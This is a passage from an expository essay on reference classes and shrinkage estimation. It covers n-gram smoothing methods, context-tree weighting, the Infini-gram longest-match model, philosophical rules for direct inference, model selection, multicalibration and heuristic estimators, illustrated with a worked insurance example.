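A broad class can also be nearly useless. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict whether an AI system will succeed on a benchmark after seeing at most 31 of its results. They start from the system's average on other benchmarks, or from a general average if it has too few results there, and combine this with the new results using a Beta prior. The table gives their prediction error on 79 system-benchmark pairs, averaged over sample sizes from 0 to 31. Always predicting 50 per cent would give an error of 0.250.

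| Centre of the prior | Prior's weight in observations | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Average on other benchmarks | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| Average on other benchmarks | 2 | 0.200 |
| Average on other benchmarks | 8 | 0.209 |
| Average on other benchmarks | 32 | 0.229 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 0.200 |

The best of these priors has the weight of only two observations, and centring it on 50 per cent works just as well as using millions of earlier results. By Mayerson's conversion, a prior with that centre and weight implies that success rates vary with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Other benchmarks therefore provide little information about a new one when treated as a single broad class. The test is not a fair trial of system-specific averages, because 46 of the 79 pairings had to use the general average, and Ergun and colleagues tuned their method on the same data. A pool of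 benchmarks similar to the new one might do better, but someone would have to decide which benchmarks are similar.

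## Blending along a chain of nested classes: text prediction

In text prediction, the preceding words define a chain of nested reference classes. To estimate the chance that the next word after "they walked across" is "the", one can look at what followed every past occurrence of "across", of "walked across", or of "they walked across". Each longer context gives a smaller class within the previous one. Researchers can check the estimates against each word of new text, so they can compare the narrowest-class rule with blending on far more cases than eighteen baseball players.

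A language model gives a probability for each possible next word. For decades the usual kind was the n-gram model, which counts sequences of n words and so uses the last n − 1 words as its context. Neural networks have replaced n-gram models for almost every practical purpose, but the older comparisons are still useful here as evidence about the rule of using the narrowest reference class.

### Backoff and interpolation

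The simplest n-gram model estimates the probability of a word in a given context as the raw share of past cases in which the word followed that context. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) imagines a text collection in which "party on" occurs twenty times, never followed by "Tuesday". The raw share for "Tuesday" is zero, so a speech recogniser relying on it could never transcribe "party on Tuesday", however clearly someone said it. If one of the twenty occurrences came from "party on Stan Chen's birthday", the raw share for "Stan" would be 5 per cent, which is far too high.

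Backoff keeps close to the narrowest-class rule. In its simplest form, it uses the longest context that has enough cases and ignores the rest. Slava Katz's 1987 version works word by word. If a word has followed the long context at least once, its estimate comes from that context alone. Katz left counts above five as they were and reduced smaller ones with the Good–Turing formula, which replaces a count of r with

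r* = (r + 1)·n_(r+1)/n_r

where n_r is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times. This has the same form as Robbins's formula for insurance claims. The reductions free some probability, which Katz gave to the words that had never followed the long context, in proportion to their estimates from the next shorter one.

Interpolation always mixes in the shorter contexts, even for words that have often followed the long one. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed this form in 1980:

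estimate = w × (raw share in this context) + (1 − w) × (estimate from the next shorter context)

The last term is itself a blend, so the formula repeats down the chain to single-word frequencies. No collection of text is large enough to fit a separate weight for every context, so researchers group contexts with similar counts and fit one weight per group.

Modelers have to fit the weights on text that they did not use for the counts. If they use the same text, the best weight for the narrowest class is always 1, because raw shares fit the data they came from better than any other estimates do. For the same reason, the narrowest-class rule always comes out best when it is tested on the records used to make its estimates.

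### A three-level example

One way to set the weights is to treat the shorter context's estimate as k earlier observations, as in the Beta formula for proportions:

estimate = (times the word followed the context + k × estimate from the next shorter context) / (occurrences of the context + k)

Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* credits this form to David MacKay and Linda Peto, who used a hierarchical Bayesian model.

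Suppose k is 5 at every level, and "the" makes up 10 per cent of all words in some invented text. "Across" occurs 50 times, 10 of them before "the". "Walked across" occurs 3 times, 2 of them before "the". Starting from the top, the estimates are

after "across": (10 + 5 × 0.10)/(50 + 5) = 0.19

after "walked across": (2 + 5 × 0.19)/(3 + 5) = 0.37

The final estimate gives a weight of 0.375 to the raw share after "walked across", 0.57 to the raw share after "across", and 0.06 to the overall frequency. With simple backoff, raising the threshold from three cases to four cuts the estimate from 0.67 to 0.20.

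The three cases of "walked across" are also among the fifty cases of "across", so the recursion counts them twice. Taking them out of the middle level lowers the final estimate from 0.37 to 0.35.

### What the comparisons found

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is the geometric mean, over the words of a test text, of one divided by the probability the model gave each word. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 100. Lower is better, and a model that assigns zero probability to even one word in the text has infinite perplexity. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode each word. A 10 per cent cut in perplexity lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.15 bits per word.

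Katz tested his method on 100 sentences. With two words of context, its perplexity was 88, compared with 89 for Jelinek and Mercer's method. The difference and the sample are too small to show which method is better. Chen and Goodman (1998), a longer study with the same title as their first, used four collections of text that ranged from one million to about 240 million words. They varied the amount of training text and tuned each method on separate data.

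A form of interpolation based on work by Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney had the lowest perplexity on all four collections, at every training size, with one or two words of context. Katz's backoff method and Jelinek and Mercer's interpolation method generally came next. Jelinek and Mercer's did better than Katz's with little training text and worse with a lot. Katz's was also the most accurate method for sequences with large counts, as we would expect from the two-level model.

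These methods differ in several ways, so the ranking alone doesn't isolate the effect of blending. Chen and Goodman also built backoff and interpolated versions of the same methods, and the interpolated versions generally did better. Goodman attributes this to words that have followed a context only once or twice. Backoff estimates their probabilities from those one or two cases, without using the shorter contexts.

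Goodman then lengthened the contexts, training on up to 284 million words of business news. Katz's method did best with about two words of context and got worse with more, because longer sequences are more likely to have occurred only once. Interpolated Kneser–Ney kept improving or levelled off, even with nineteen words of context. With the full training set, a fourth word of context saved 0.06 bits, a fifth saved 0.02 and a sixth 0.01. With only 100,000 words of training text, the gains stopped after the second word of context.

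This result seems the most damaging to the narrowest-class rule. Under backoff, collecting statistics on narrower classes eventually made predictions worse, even though statistics on the broader classes were still available. Under interpolation, the narrower classes did almost no harm, and they helped when there was enough text.

### Kneser–Ney and the Pitman–Yor model

Kneser and Ney's method subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every word that has followed a context. If the context has occurred N times, before m different words, and the word in question followed it c times, the interpolated estimate is

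(c − D)/N + (D·m/N) × (estimate from the next shorter context)

with the first term set to zero if c is zero. The weight on the shorter context now depends on how varied the following words were as well as on how many cases there are. With D = 0.75, a context that has occurred 50 times before only two different words leaves a weight of 0.03 for the shorter context. If 40 different words followed it, that weight is 0.60. The earlier formula with k = 5 gives 0.09 in both cases.

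The method also changes how the broad value is calculated. "Francisco" may be a common word in a newspaper, but it almost always follows "San". A model that blended in its overall frequency would give "Francisco" too high a probability after words it has never followed. Kneser and Ney instead count how many different words it has followed, so a thousand occurrences after "San" count once. Similarly, one very large class should not dominate the broad value in the two-level model.

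Engineers adopted the method because it worked. Teh (2006) showed in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model Based On Pitman-Yor Processes* that the method approximates a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Pitman–Yor process is a prior distribution over lists of word probabilities. In Teh's model, the list for each context varies around the list for the next shorter context, and the list for the empty context varies around equal probabilities for all words in the vocabulary.

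The model treats each occurrence of a word after a context either as a repeat of an earlier occurrence there or as a fresh draw from the shorter context's list. Only fresh draws count as evidence about the shorter context. If t of a word's c occurrences are fresh draws, and the context has T fresh draws in all, the estimate is

(c − d·t)/(θ + N) + ((θ + d·T)/(θ + N)) × (estimate from the next shorter context)

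where d is a discount and θ is a strength, both of which depend on the length of the context. Nobody observes which occurrences are fresh draws, so Teh averages over plausible divisions by repeated sampling.

Setting d to zero gives the recursion in the three-level example, with θ in place of k. Setting θ to zero and counting exactly one fresh draw for each different word in each context gives interpolated Kneser–Ney. A positive d suits language better than d = 0 because the number of different words then grows as a power of the length of the text, with many rare words, instead of only logarithmically.

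Teh trained four methods on 14 million words of news and measured their perplexity on about a million more. The hierarchical Dirichlet model is MacKay and Peto's, with d = 0. Modified Kneser–Ney, which Chen and Goodman introduced, uses separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more.

| Method | One word of context | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Dirichlet | 180.6 | 140.5 | 136.6 |
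| Interpolated Kneser–Ney | 169.9 | 116.7 | 106.1 |
| Hierarchical Pitman–Yor | 169.6 | 114.3 | 103.8 |
| Modified Kneser–Ney | 169.2 | 113.6 | 102.4 |

The full Bayesian model beats its approximation but does slightly worse than modified Kneser–Ney. Teh suspects that this is because the model doesn't describe language perfectly, while the Kneser–Ney discounts were tuned directly for prediction. When he tuned the Pitman–Yor parameters in a similar way, the model's perplexity with two words of context fell to 113.2.

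A hierarchical model can have the right classes in the right order and still weight them badly. Like interpolated Kneser–Ney, the Dirichlet model shrinks every context toward the one above. It fits the strength of that shrinkage to the data, but with two words of context its perplexity is about 20 per cent higher than Kneser–Ney's.

### Which word to drop

The order in which words are dropped is also a choice. N-gram models drop the earliest word first, on the assumption that distant words matter least. Goodman gives the example of a text that contains "show Stan a good time" but never "show John a good time". To predict "time" after "show John a good", an n-gram model drops "show" and then "John", losing the most useful word along with the useless one. A skipping model leaves out only "John" and uses the class of contexts that match in every other word.

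The narrowest-class rule doesn't choose between overlapping classes of this kind, as in the case of Reichenbach's tubercular man, but interpolation can average their estimates. A model can also group similar words, so that "party on Wednesday" counts as evidence about "party on Tuesday". In Goodman's tests, the best grouping saved about 0.2 bits with 100,000 words of training text and 0.1 bits with 284 million. With the least training text, the groups were probably poor, and some models that relied on them did worse than an ordinary model with two words of context. Models that also blended in the ordinary word-by-word estimate were less vulnerable to poor groups.

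### Averaging over every depth

The number of previous symbols that help predict the next one can depend on what those symbols are. In a sequence of zeros and ones, the last symbol might be all that matters if it is a 1, but if it is a 0, the symbol before it might matter too. A tree of contexts can describe such a pattern, but the analyst usually doesn't know which tree is right. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, average over all trees up to a chosen depth.

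For each context s, the method calculates the probability of the symbols that followed it in two ways. One, P_e, treats s as narrow enough, so that a single unknown frequency applies to all its cases. The other splits s into the two longer contexts 0s and 1s and multiplies their probabilities together. The method then takes the average:

P_s = ½·P_e + ½·P_0s·P_1s

At the greatest depth, P_s equals P_e. Computing P_s from there back to the empty context averages over every tree. There are 458,330 trees when the greatest depth is five, but the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Each context starts with equal weight on stopping and splitting, and the weight then moves toward the option that has predicted the past symbols better.

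The authors' purpose was data compression, where a symbol with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions mean shorter files. The guarantee in *The context-tree weighting method* limits how many more bits the method uses than a code that knew the right tree and frequencies. The limit adds up the costs of not knowing the tree, of not knowing the frequencies, and of rounding in the code. For a tree with S contexts and a sequence of T symbols, where T is at least S, it is

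(2S − 1) + (S/2)·log₂(T/S) + S + 2

With three contexts and 10,000 symbols, this comes to about 28 bits, or 0.003 bits per symbol. Like Stein's theorem, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the true values arose. It holds for every sequence of every length, and the method achieves a known lower bound on this kind of overhead. But the guarantee only compares the method with trees up to the chosen depth, so if none of those trees predicts well, their average won't either.

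### The longest match in trillions of words

The best case for the narrowest class in text prediction comes from a much larger collection of text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search index of five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its model finds the longest string at the end of a prompt that also occurs in the collection, and predicts only from what followed that string there. One occurrence is enough, so the model applies the narrowest-class rule with almost no requirement that the statistics be reliable.

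The main test used 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The model gave more than half of its probability to the correct next token 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to four tokens of context. The figure was above 75 per cent when the match was at least fifteen tokens long. Accuracy depended little on how often the matching string had occurred.

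That last finding appears to contradict the idea that weight should grow with the number of cases. A likely explanation is that a long match often falls in the middle of a name, a stock phrase or a long word, where the context almost determines the next token. The variance σ² within such a class is close to zero, so k = σ²/τ² is small and even one case should get most of the weight. The model was good at completing words such as "hippopotamus" and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts, for example when predicting the first token of a name, where matching the recent wording helps less.

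The model is also much better at guessing the next token than at estimating its probability. For more than half of the tokens in the test, the matched text had always been followed by the same token, so the model gave that token a probability of 1. It was right in about 75 per cent of these cases. In the rest, it gave the correct token a probability of zero, so this happened for at least one token in eight overall. The model's own perplexity is therefore infinite, and Liu and colleagues don't report it. Their comparison with the shorter model shows that long contexts are valuable when there is enough text. Neither model blends long and short contexts, so the comparison doesn't show that the short ones should be ignored.

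To get usable probabilities, Liu and colleagues mix the longest-match estimate with a neural model's. They use one weight when the matched text has had only one continuation and another when it has had several, and tune both on separate text. The table gives perplexities for three sizes of Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023. These figures are per token, so they are not comparable with Teh's.

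| Neural model | Alone | Mixed, 360 billion tokens | Mixed, 1.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

With the larger collection, the mixture based on the 13-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Mixing helps because the two kinds of estimate tend to fail on different tokens. Where Llama 2 gave the correct token a very low probability, the longest match still predicted it more than 20 per cent of the time, and about half the time if the match had a single continuation. The gain was larger for GPT-2, an older model trained on different text, than for models of similar size trained on the same collection. The gain also tended to shrink as the neural models got bigger, so it may be smaller for current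 models, which are far stronger than any of these.

Although the mixture lowered perplexity, Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it might not help with open-ended text generation and could even harm it, because the longest match sometimes led to a completely irrelevant token. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from genuine text, so a bad prediction affects the score only at that token. When the model generates text, the irrelevant token becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

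## Philosophical rules for narrow but imprecise evidence

Researchers who predict text can test a weighting scheme on millions of words. Philosophers who write about direct inference usually start with one person and look for a rule that determines which frequency should fix her probability. This is hard when the frequency is imprecise in a narrow class but precise in the broad class that contains it. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann 2017) addresses this problem.

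The insurer's sports-car driver is an example. Suppose there are 100,000 drivers under twenty-five, and exactly 10 per cent of them claimed last year. A thousand of the drivers own the sports car. The insurer has records for twelve of these owners, three of whom claimed. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the claim rate of all 1,000 owners runs from 5.5 to 57.2 per cent.

### Kyburg and Teng's intervals

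Kyburg and Teng (2009), in *Evidential Probability*, start from the idea that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and depend on everything we know about the event. Their rules, as Wallmann sets them out, give each class an interval of possible frequencies, which has zero width if the frequency is precise. Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other, and we then use the interval for the narrower class. If one interval lies inside the other, we use the tighter one, even if it belongs to the broader class.

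For the driver, 10 per cent lies inside the interval from 5.5 to 57.2, so her probability is 10 per cent and the three claims have no effect on it. Suppose the insurer finds more records, and a quarter of the owners in them claimed. With six claims among 24 owners, the interval runs from 9.8 to 46.7 and her probability is still 10 per cent. With seven among 28, it runs from 10.7 to 44.9. This interval excludes 10 per cent and so conflicts with it, which means that four more records have changed her probability from exactly 10 per cent to the whole of that range.

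Wallmann objects to this instability and to the way the rules treat all values in an interval alike, even though a sample usually makes the middle values more credible than the ends. He borrows a 1987 example from Stone, in which the Ace Urn Company orders 51 per cent red balls and its Taiwan division orders somewhere between 1 and 52 per cent. Kyburg and Teng's rules give a ball from a Taiwan urn a 51 per cent chance of being red, so a bettor following them should choose red, but Stone and Wallmann would bet on black.

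The two-level model supports them in most cases. Suppose we centre a normal prior for the division's rate on 51 per cent and then learn that the rate can't exceed 52. The estimate must fall, and it drops below 50 per cent if the standard deviation of rates across divisions is more than about two percentage points.

### Thorn's expected frequencies

Thorn takes nearly the opposite view in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, arguing that even slight information about a narrower class defeats an inference from the broader one, as long as the narrower class isn't artificial. The probability should then equal the narrower class's expected frequency, the average of its possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities.

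He defends this choice in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Suppose we can't tell the members of a class apart, so we have to give them all the same probability v, and a share f of them have the property in question. The average squared error is

(v − f)² + f(1 − f)

This is smallest when v equals f. Thorn proves the same for every proper scoring rule, a measure of accuracy on which people never expect to score better by reporting a probability other than their own. If we don't know f, setting v to the expected value of f minimises the expected error.

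Thorn finds the expected frequency by treating the narrow class as one of the groups of its size that could be formed from the broad class. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, as are either two or three of the ten soldiers in its command unit. Slightly more of the possible groups of ten contain two non-commissioned officers than contain three, so the frequencies of 20 and 30 per cent get weights of 0.515 and 0.485. The expected frequency is therefore 24.85 per cent.

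Thorn shares the combinatorial idea with John Pollock, who supervised his thesis, *Three Problems of Direct Inference* (2007). In Pollock's example, a subset of ten million objects can have any number of members from zero to ten million, but 99 per cent of subsets have within about 0.08 per cent of five million. Similarly, nearly all large groups drawn from a population have close to the population's frequency of a given trait.

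For the driver, we consider every group of 1,000 among the 100,000 young drivers and discard those with claim rates outside the interval from 5.5 to 57.2 per cent. The groups' rates have a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points around 10 per cent, so we discard almost none, and the expected frequency is 10.0 per cent. If the insurer had no records of owners, the method would give exactly 10 per cent, as the hierarchical model does for a class without data.

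### Wallmann's prior

Wallmann argues that Thorn counts the wrong subclasses. Smoking rates in the United States differ strongly by sex, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if these classes resembled random subsets of the population. People choose reference classes because they think the defining property affects the outcome, and they are often right. Wallmann therefore wants to count only the subclasses that people use in direct inference. He calls the distribution of the outcome's frequency across these subclasses a natural distribution, uses it as a prior, and updates it on the sample from the narrow class.

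The two-level model makes the objection precise. Thorn's groups have the spread we would see if the sports cars had been assigned to young drivers at random. If we used this distribution as a prior, the three claims among twelve owners would raise the estimate only from 10 to 10.2 per cent. Claim rates should vary much more between actual car models. If their standard deviation is five points, the prior carries the same weight as 35 observations and the estimate is 13.8 per cent.

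The table compares the answers, in per cent, as the sample grows. The last column assumes a Beta prior with that five-point standard deviation. It shows both Wallmann's answer and the hierarchical one, because the two calculations are the same once the prior is fixed.

| Claims in the sample | 95% interval | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn's subset method | Wallmann and the hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
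| 3 of 12 | 5.5 to 57.2 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 6 of 24 | 9.8 to 46.7 | 10 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| 7 of 28 | 10.7 to 44.9 | 10.7 to 44.9 | 11.2 | 16.7 |
| 25 of 100 | 16.9 to 34.7 | 16.9 to 34.7 | 17.0 | 21.1 |

The estimate from Thorn's subset method doesn't jump, but it stays as close to 10 per cent as the interval allows. With 100 records, it is almost exactly the interval's lower end.

In one of Wallmann's weaker counterexamples, the command unit's frequency is either 20 per cent or some higher figure, and raising the higher figure can lower Thorn's answer. The expected frequency is 26.6 per cent when the alternative is 40, 24.6 when it is 50 and 21.6 when it is 60. Any prior concentrated near 25 per cent produces this odd-looking result, because it makes more extreme alternatives less credible. A normal prior with a standard deviation of ten points gives 25, 21 and 20 per cent for the same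 three alternatives. The real problem with Thorn's distribution is that it is so narrow.

In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn discusses a problem he credits to Wallmann. A broad class has a frequency of 80 per cent, and a sample from a narrow class makes it virtually certain that the frequency there is between 45 and 55 per cent. The subset method gives 54.97 per cent. Thorn agrees that this figure is implausible when the range comes from a sample, but defends it when the range is known from a full count.

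His revised method combines the subsets with the sample. In his example, about 20 per cent of ten million Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, as did 40 per cent of a sample from Nuremberg. The expected frequency for Nuremberg lies between 35.7 and 39.4 per cent if the sample has 100 voters, and between 38.6 and 39.9 per cent if it has 1,000. The revised method is much closer to shrinkage, because the pull toward 20 per cent weakens as the sample grows. But it doesn't account for how much Bavarian cities differ politically. With a sample of 100, the hierarchical estimate would be 24 per cent if the party's share varied between cities with a standard deviation of two points, 32 per cent with five points and 37 per cent with ten.

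Wallmann also proposes that data from the narrow class should get more weight than expectations based on the broad one. This principle doesn't fit well with his own Bayesian method, which gives the records of 12 owners a weight of only 0.26 when the prior is worth 35 observations. The principle holds once the sample is larger than the prior's equivalent number of observations, but the conflict arises when samples are small.

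### Whether shrinkage breaks the rule

Thorn's version of the narrowest-class rule seems to allow hierarchical Bayes. The posterior mean of 13.8 per cent is an expected claim rate for owners of the sports car, so an insurer who uses it follows the rule, using the best available figure for the narrow class. The records of other drivers only help to estimate that figure.

The opposing argument is that a rule this flexible excludes nothing. Thorn himself observes that the probability that an individual has a property equals the expected frequency of the property in the class containing only that individual. Every probability, including the 10 per cent that complete pooling gives the driver, is therefore an expected frequency in the narrowest possible class. The rule had practical content because usable statistics for a narrow class were supposed to make broader classes irrelevant, but in the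 hierarchical model the broader classes still affect the estimate. If 20 per cent of young drivers had claimed instead of 10, the estimate from the same twelve owners would be about 21 per cent instead of 14.

As with the small counties, the hierarchical analyst follows the rule about what to estimate but not the rule about what evidence to use. This departs much further from Kyburg and Teng than from Thorn, who already lets the broad frequency influence the expected frequency of the narrow class. Thorn and the hierarchical analyst differ mainly in where they get the prior.

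### What justifies the prior

Thorn's prior comes from counting how many groups of 1,000 drivers have a given claim rate, which requires no judgment about cars. Wallmann's prior is more realistic, but someone has to find it. He suggests either collecting a sample of the direct inferences people actually draw or assuming the prior has plausible properties, such as an average equal to the broad class's frequency. He leaves the details to further research.

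Empirical Bayes estimates the spread from the records of other car models. But pooling the sports car with those models requires a judgment that they are exchangeable, which the frequencies alone don't provide.

Wallmann's argument against Thorn has the same problem. He applies the narrowest-class rule to collections of classes. The classes people use are a narrower collection than all possible subsets, so he concludes that their frequencies should take precedence. By the same reasoning, classes defined by car model should take precedence over all the classes people use, and sports cars over all car models, so the insurer must still choose a pool.

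Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects not only frequentism but also versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability. Other versions appear to escape it, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide belief and action. On this view, an analyst who may choose any between-class variance avoids the problem but gives others no reason to trust the result. Estimating the variance from a pool of classes provides a reason, but the analyst must then defend the choice of pool.

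That demand is fair, but refusing to use a prior has drawbacks too. According to Wallmann, Jon Williamson minimises the worst possible expected loss instead of maximising expected accuracy. He takes an interval for the frequency and selects the value in it closest to one half. If the insurer had only the twelve owners' records, the interval from 5.5 to 57.2 per cent would give a claim probability of 50 per cent, twice the owners' observed rate.

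### Choosing one class by model selection

In court, the two sides often benefit from different reference classes. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) mentions statistics on the rarity of a DNA profile, the value of damaged property and the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Cheng's full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposes choosing among classes by statistical model selection. Each way of classifying the cases is a model, and a more detailed model is preferred only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra detail.

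The Akaike information criterion is a common way to make this trade-off. It charges two points for each estimated parameter and credits a model with twice the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. Allowing sports-car owners their own claim rate adds one parameter. With three claims among twelve owners, the improvement in fit is

2 × [3 ln(0.25/0.10) + 9 ln(0.75/0.90)] = 2.2

This is just above 2, so the criterion selects the narrow class and the driver's probability is 25 per cent. With two claims, the improvement would be only 0.5 and her probability would be 10 per cent. The hierarchical estimate changes much less, from 11.7 per cent with two claims to 13.8 per cent with three. The choice of class also depends on the criterion. The Bayesian information criterion selects the broad class in both cases, because its penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations,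 which is about 2.5 for twelve records.

Model selection thus gives both sides a test they can check, instead of an argument about which class is natural. Cheng presents it as a way for litigants to offer and contest statistical evidence, and a single named class is probably easier to argue about than a weighted average. But when used to estimate the driver's risk, it has the same weakness near the threshold as a significance test that chooses between pooling and separate averages.

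Classes in real disputes also overlap. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin 2010), a reply to Cheng, begins with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, and neither class contains the other.

### A class made from disagreement

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that finite data can't settle the probability for one individual. They distinguish this from the problem "at scale", where a predictor gives a probability to everyone in a population. The problem would arise at scale if two predictors matched the observed frequencies in every class anyone had checked, yet often gave the same people very different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert show that the people on whom the predictors disagree form a new class, and that data from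 this class will count against at least one predictor.

Suppose the insurer has two predictors for its 100,000 young drivers, and they differ by more than five percentage points for 8,000 of them. The insurer divides these 8,000 by which predictor gives the higher figure, because otherwise one predictor could be too high for some drivers and too low for others, and the errors could cancel in the average. Say the second predictor is higher for 5,000 of them. For these drivers, the first predicts an average claim rate of 10 per cent and the second predicts 25 per cent, so the observed rate can't be close to both.

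If 21 per cent of the 5,000 claimed, the first predictor is 11 points too low on average, so the insurer adds 11 points to each of that predictor's predictions for these drivers. The second is four points too high, so the insurer can correct it too. The insurer then looks for a new region of disagreement and repeats the process.

Each correction lowers the predictor's mean squared error over the population by

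(share of the population in the class) × (average error in the class)²

This is the bias term in the identity for mean squared error, and the correction removes it. For the first predictor, this reduces the error by 0.05 × 0.11², or about 0.0006.

The process has to stop because squared error can't fall below zero. The insurer continues as long as the predictors differ by more than a tolerance ε for at least a share ε of drivers. The larger part of the disagreement region contains at least ε/2 of the population. The two average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one is off by more than ε/2. Correcting that predictor there lowers its squared error by at least ε³/8.

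Roth and Tolbert illustrate the requirements with predictors whose squared error is at most 0.1. They want the predictions to agree within five points for 95 per cent of people, with 95 per cent confidence. They estimate that this takes about 800 rounds and no more than 34,000 records. Both figures omit constant factors, so they show only the rough scale. Even with exact frequencies, the argument above guarantees only that each predictor needs no more than 6,400 corrections. The data requirement doesn't depend on how many facts the insurer has about each driver, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about eleven.

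The result removes widespread disagreement between predictors, but it doesn't ensure that either is right about a small class. The 1,000 sports-car owners are only 1 per cent of young drivers, so a tolerance of 5 per cent would let one predictor keep giving every owner a probability of 10 per cent while the other gave 25 per cent. If both predictors use only age, they agree from the start, so the process never begins, even if the owners' true rate is 25 per cent.

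### Right on average in many classes

The insurer can also list the classes it cares about in advance. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a predictor's average prediction in each listed class to be within a tolerance of the observed frequency there. The classes may overlap, and some may be defined by the predictions themselves, such as everyone with a predicted probability of 20 per cent. To meet the requirement, the insurer finds a class in which the predictor fails, shifts the predictions there by the average error, and checks the list again. A correction for sports-car owners may push the average for rural drivers outside the tolerance, but each correction lowers the total squared error, so the process eventually stops.

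An individual can still receive almost any probability. Roth and Tolbert use an example with 1,000 people at a rodeo, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, must have paid, because otherwise there would be eleven payers. But if twenty people had paid in all, a predictor could give Alfred a probability of 0 or 1 of having paid and still match all three frequencies by adjusting the probabilities of the others.

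One reason small classes get weaker guarantees is that correcting them does little to reduce the total error. Suppose the insurer stops when no correction would lower the squared error by more than 0.0001. A class containing a share μ of the population can then have an average error as large as √(0.0001/μ). That limit is one percentage point for the whole population, ten points for a class with 1 per cent of it, and 32 points for a class with 0.1 per cent.

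The other reason is a lack of records. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for an insurer with 34,000 records in all, assuming that the true rates of the classes have a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of five points.

| Share of all drivers | Records in the class | Error of the class's own frequency | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,700 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
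| 1% | 340 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 34 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.035% | 12 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

An insurer that wants predictions within five points of the true class rates can't reliably check its predictions for the two smallest classes against those classes' own frequencies. If it leaves these classes off the list, the predictions for them depend only on the starting predictor and the corrections for other classes. In this respect, multicalibration is more like New Mexico's cut-off for cancer rates than like shrinkage.

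Shrinkage can use even the twelve records, but it halves the typical error only if the classes are as similar as the prior implies. Multicalibration works without that assumption, but it requires enough records in each class, and the records must be representative of the people the predictor will be used on.

The two methods can be combined, since the corrections can start from any predictor. An insurer could begin with hierarchical estimates and then correct the classes that have enough records. This would help with groups like the specialist hospitals in the earlier example, whose estimates were too low after pooling with general hospitals. If specialist hospitals were on the list of classes to check and had enough patients, the check would find the error.

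## Weighting coarse and fine heuristic estimates of a computed quantity

Statisticians estimate a county's true cancer risk from records because nobody can calculate it. Other quantities are completely determined by a formula or computer program but would take too long to compute. One can estimate such a quantity by taking account of some of the formula's or program's structure and ignoring the rest. A finer estimate takes account of more structure than a coarser one, much as a narrow reference class uses more information about a case than a broad one. As with reference classes, one can use the finest available estimate alone or blend it with coarser ones.

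### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Mathematicians often make estimates of this kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability of about 1/ln² N, giving about N/ln² N twin primes below N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections, including this one, together raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent.

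The first step in this argument is the presumption of independence, which means treating two parts of a calculation as unrelated until someone shows that they are related. This can fail badly. For example, it leads to the prediction that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that would carry out this kind of reasoning. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The idea is still largely hypothetical. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of none that has all six.

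*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a heuristic estimator should behave with the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5. After a proof for each of the twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

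The first proof therefore made the estimate slightly less accurate. The 2022 paper had already warned that even a very good estimator would sometimes get worse after a valid argument. A finer estimate can be better only on average, so the analyst has to decide what to average over.

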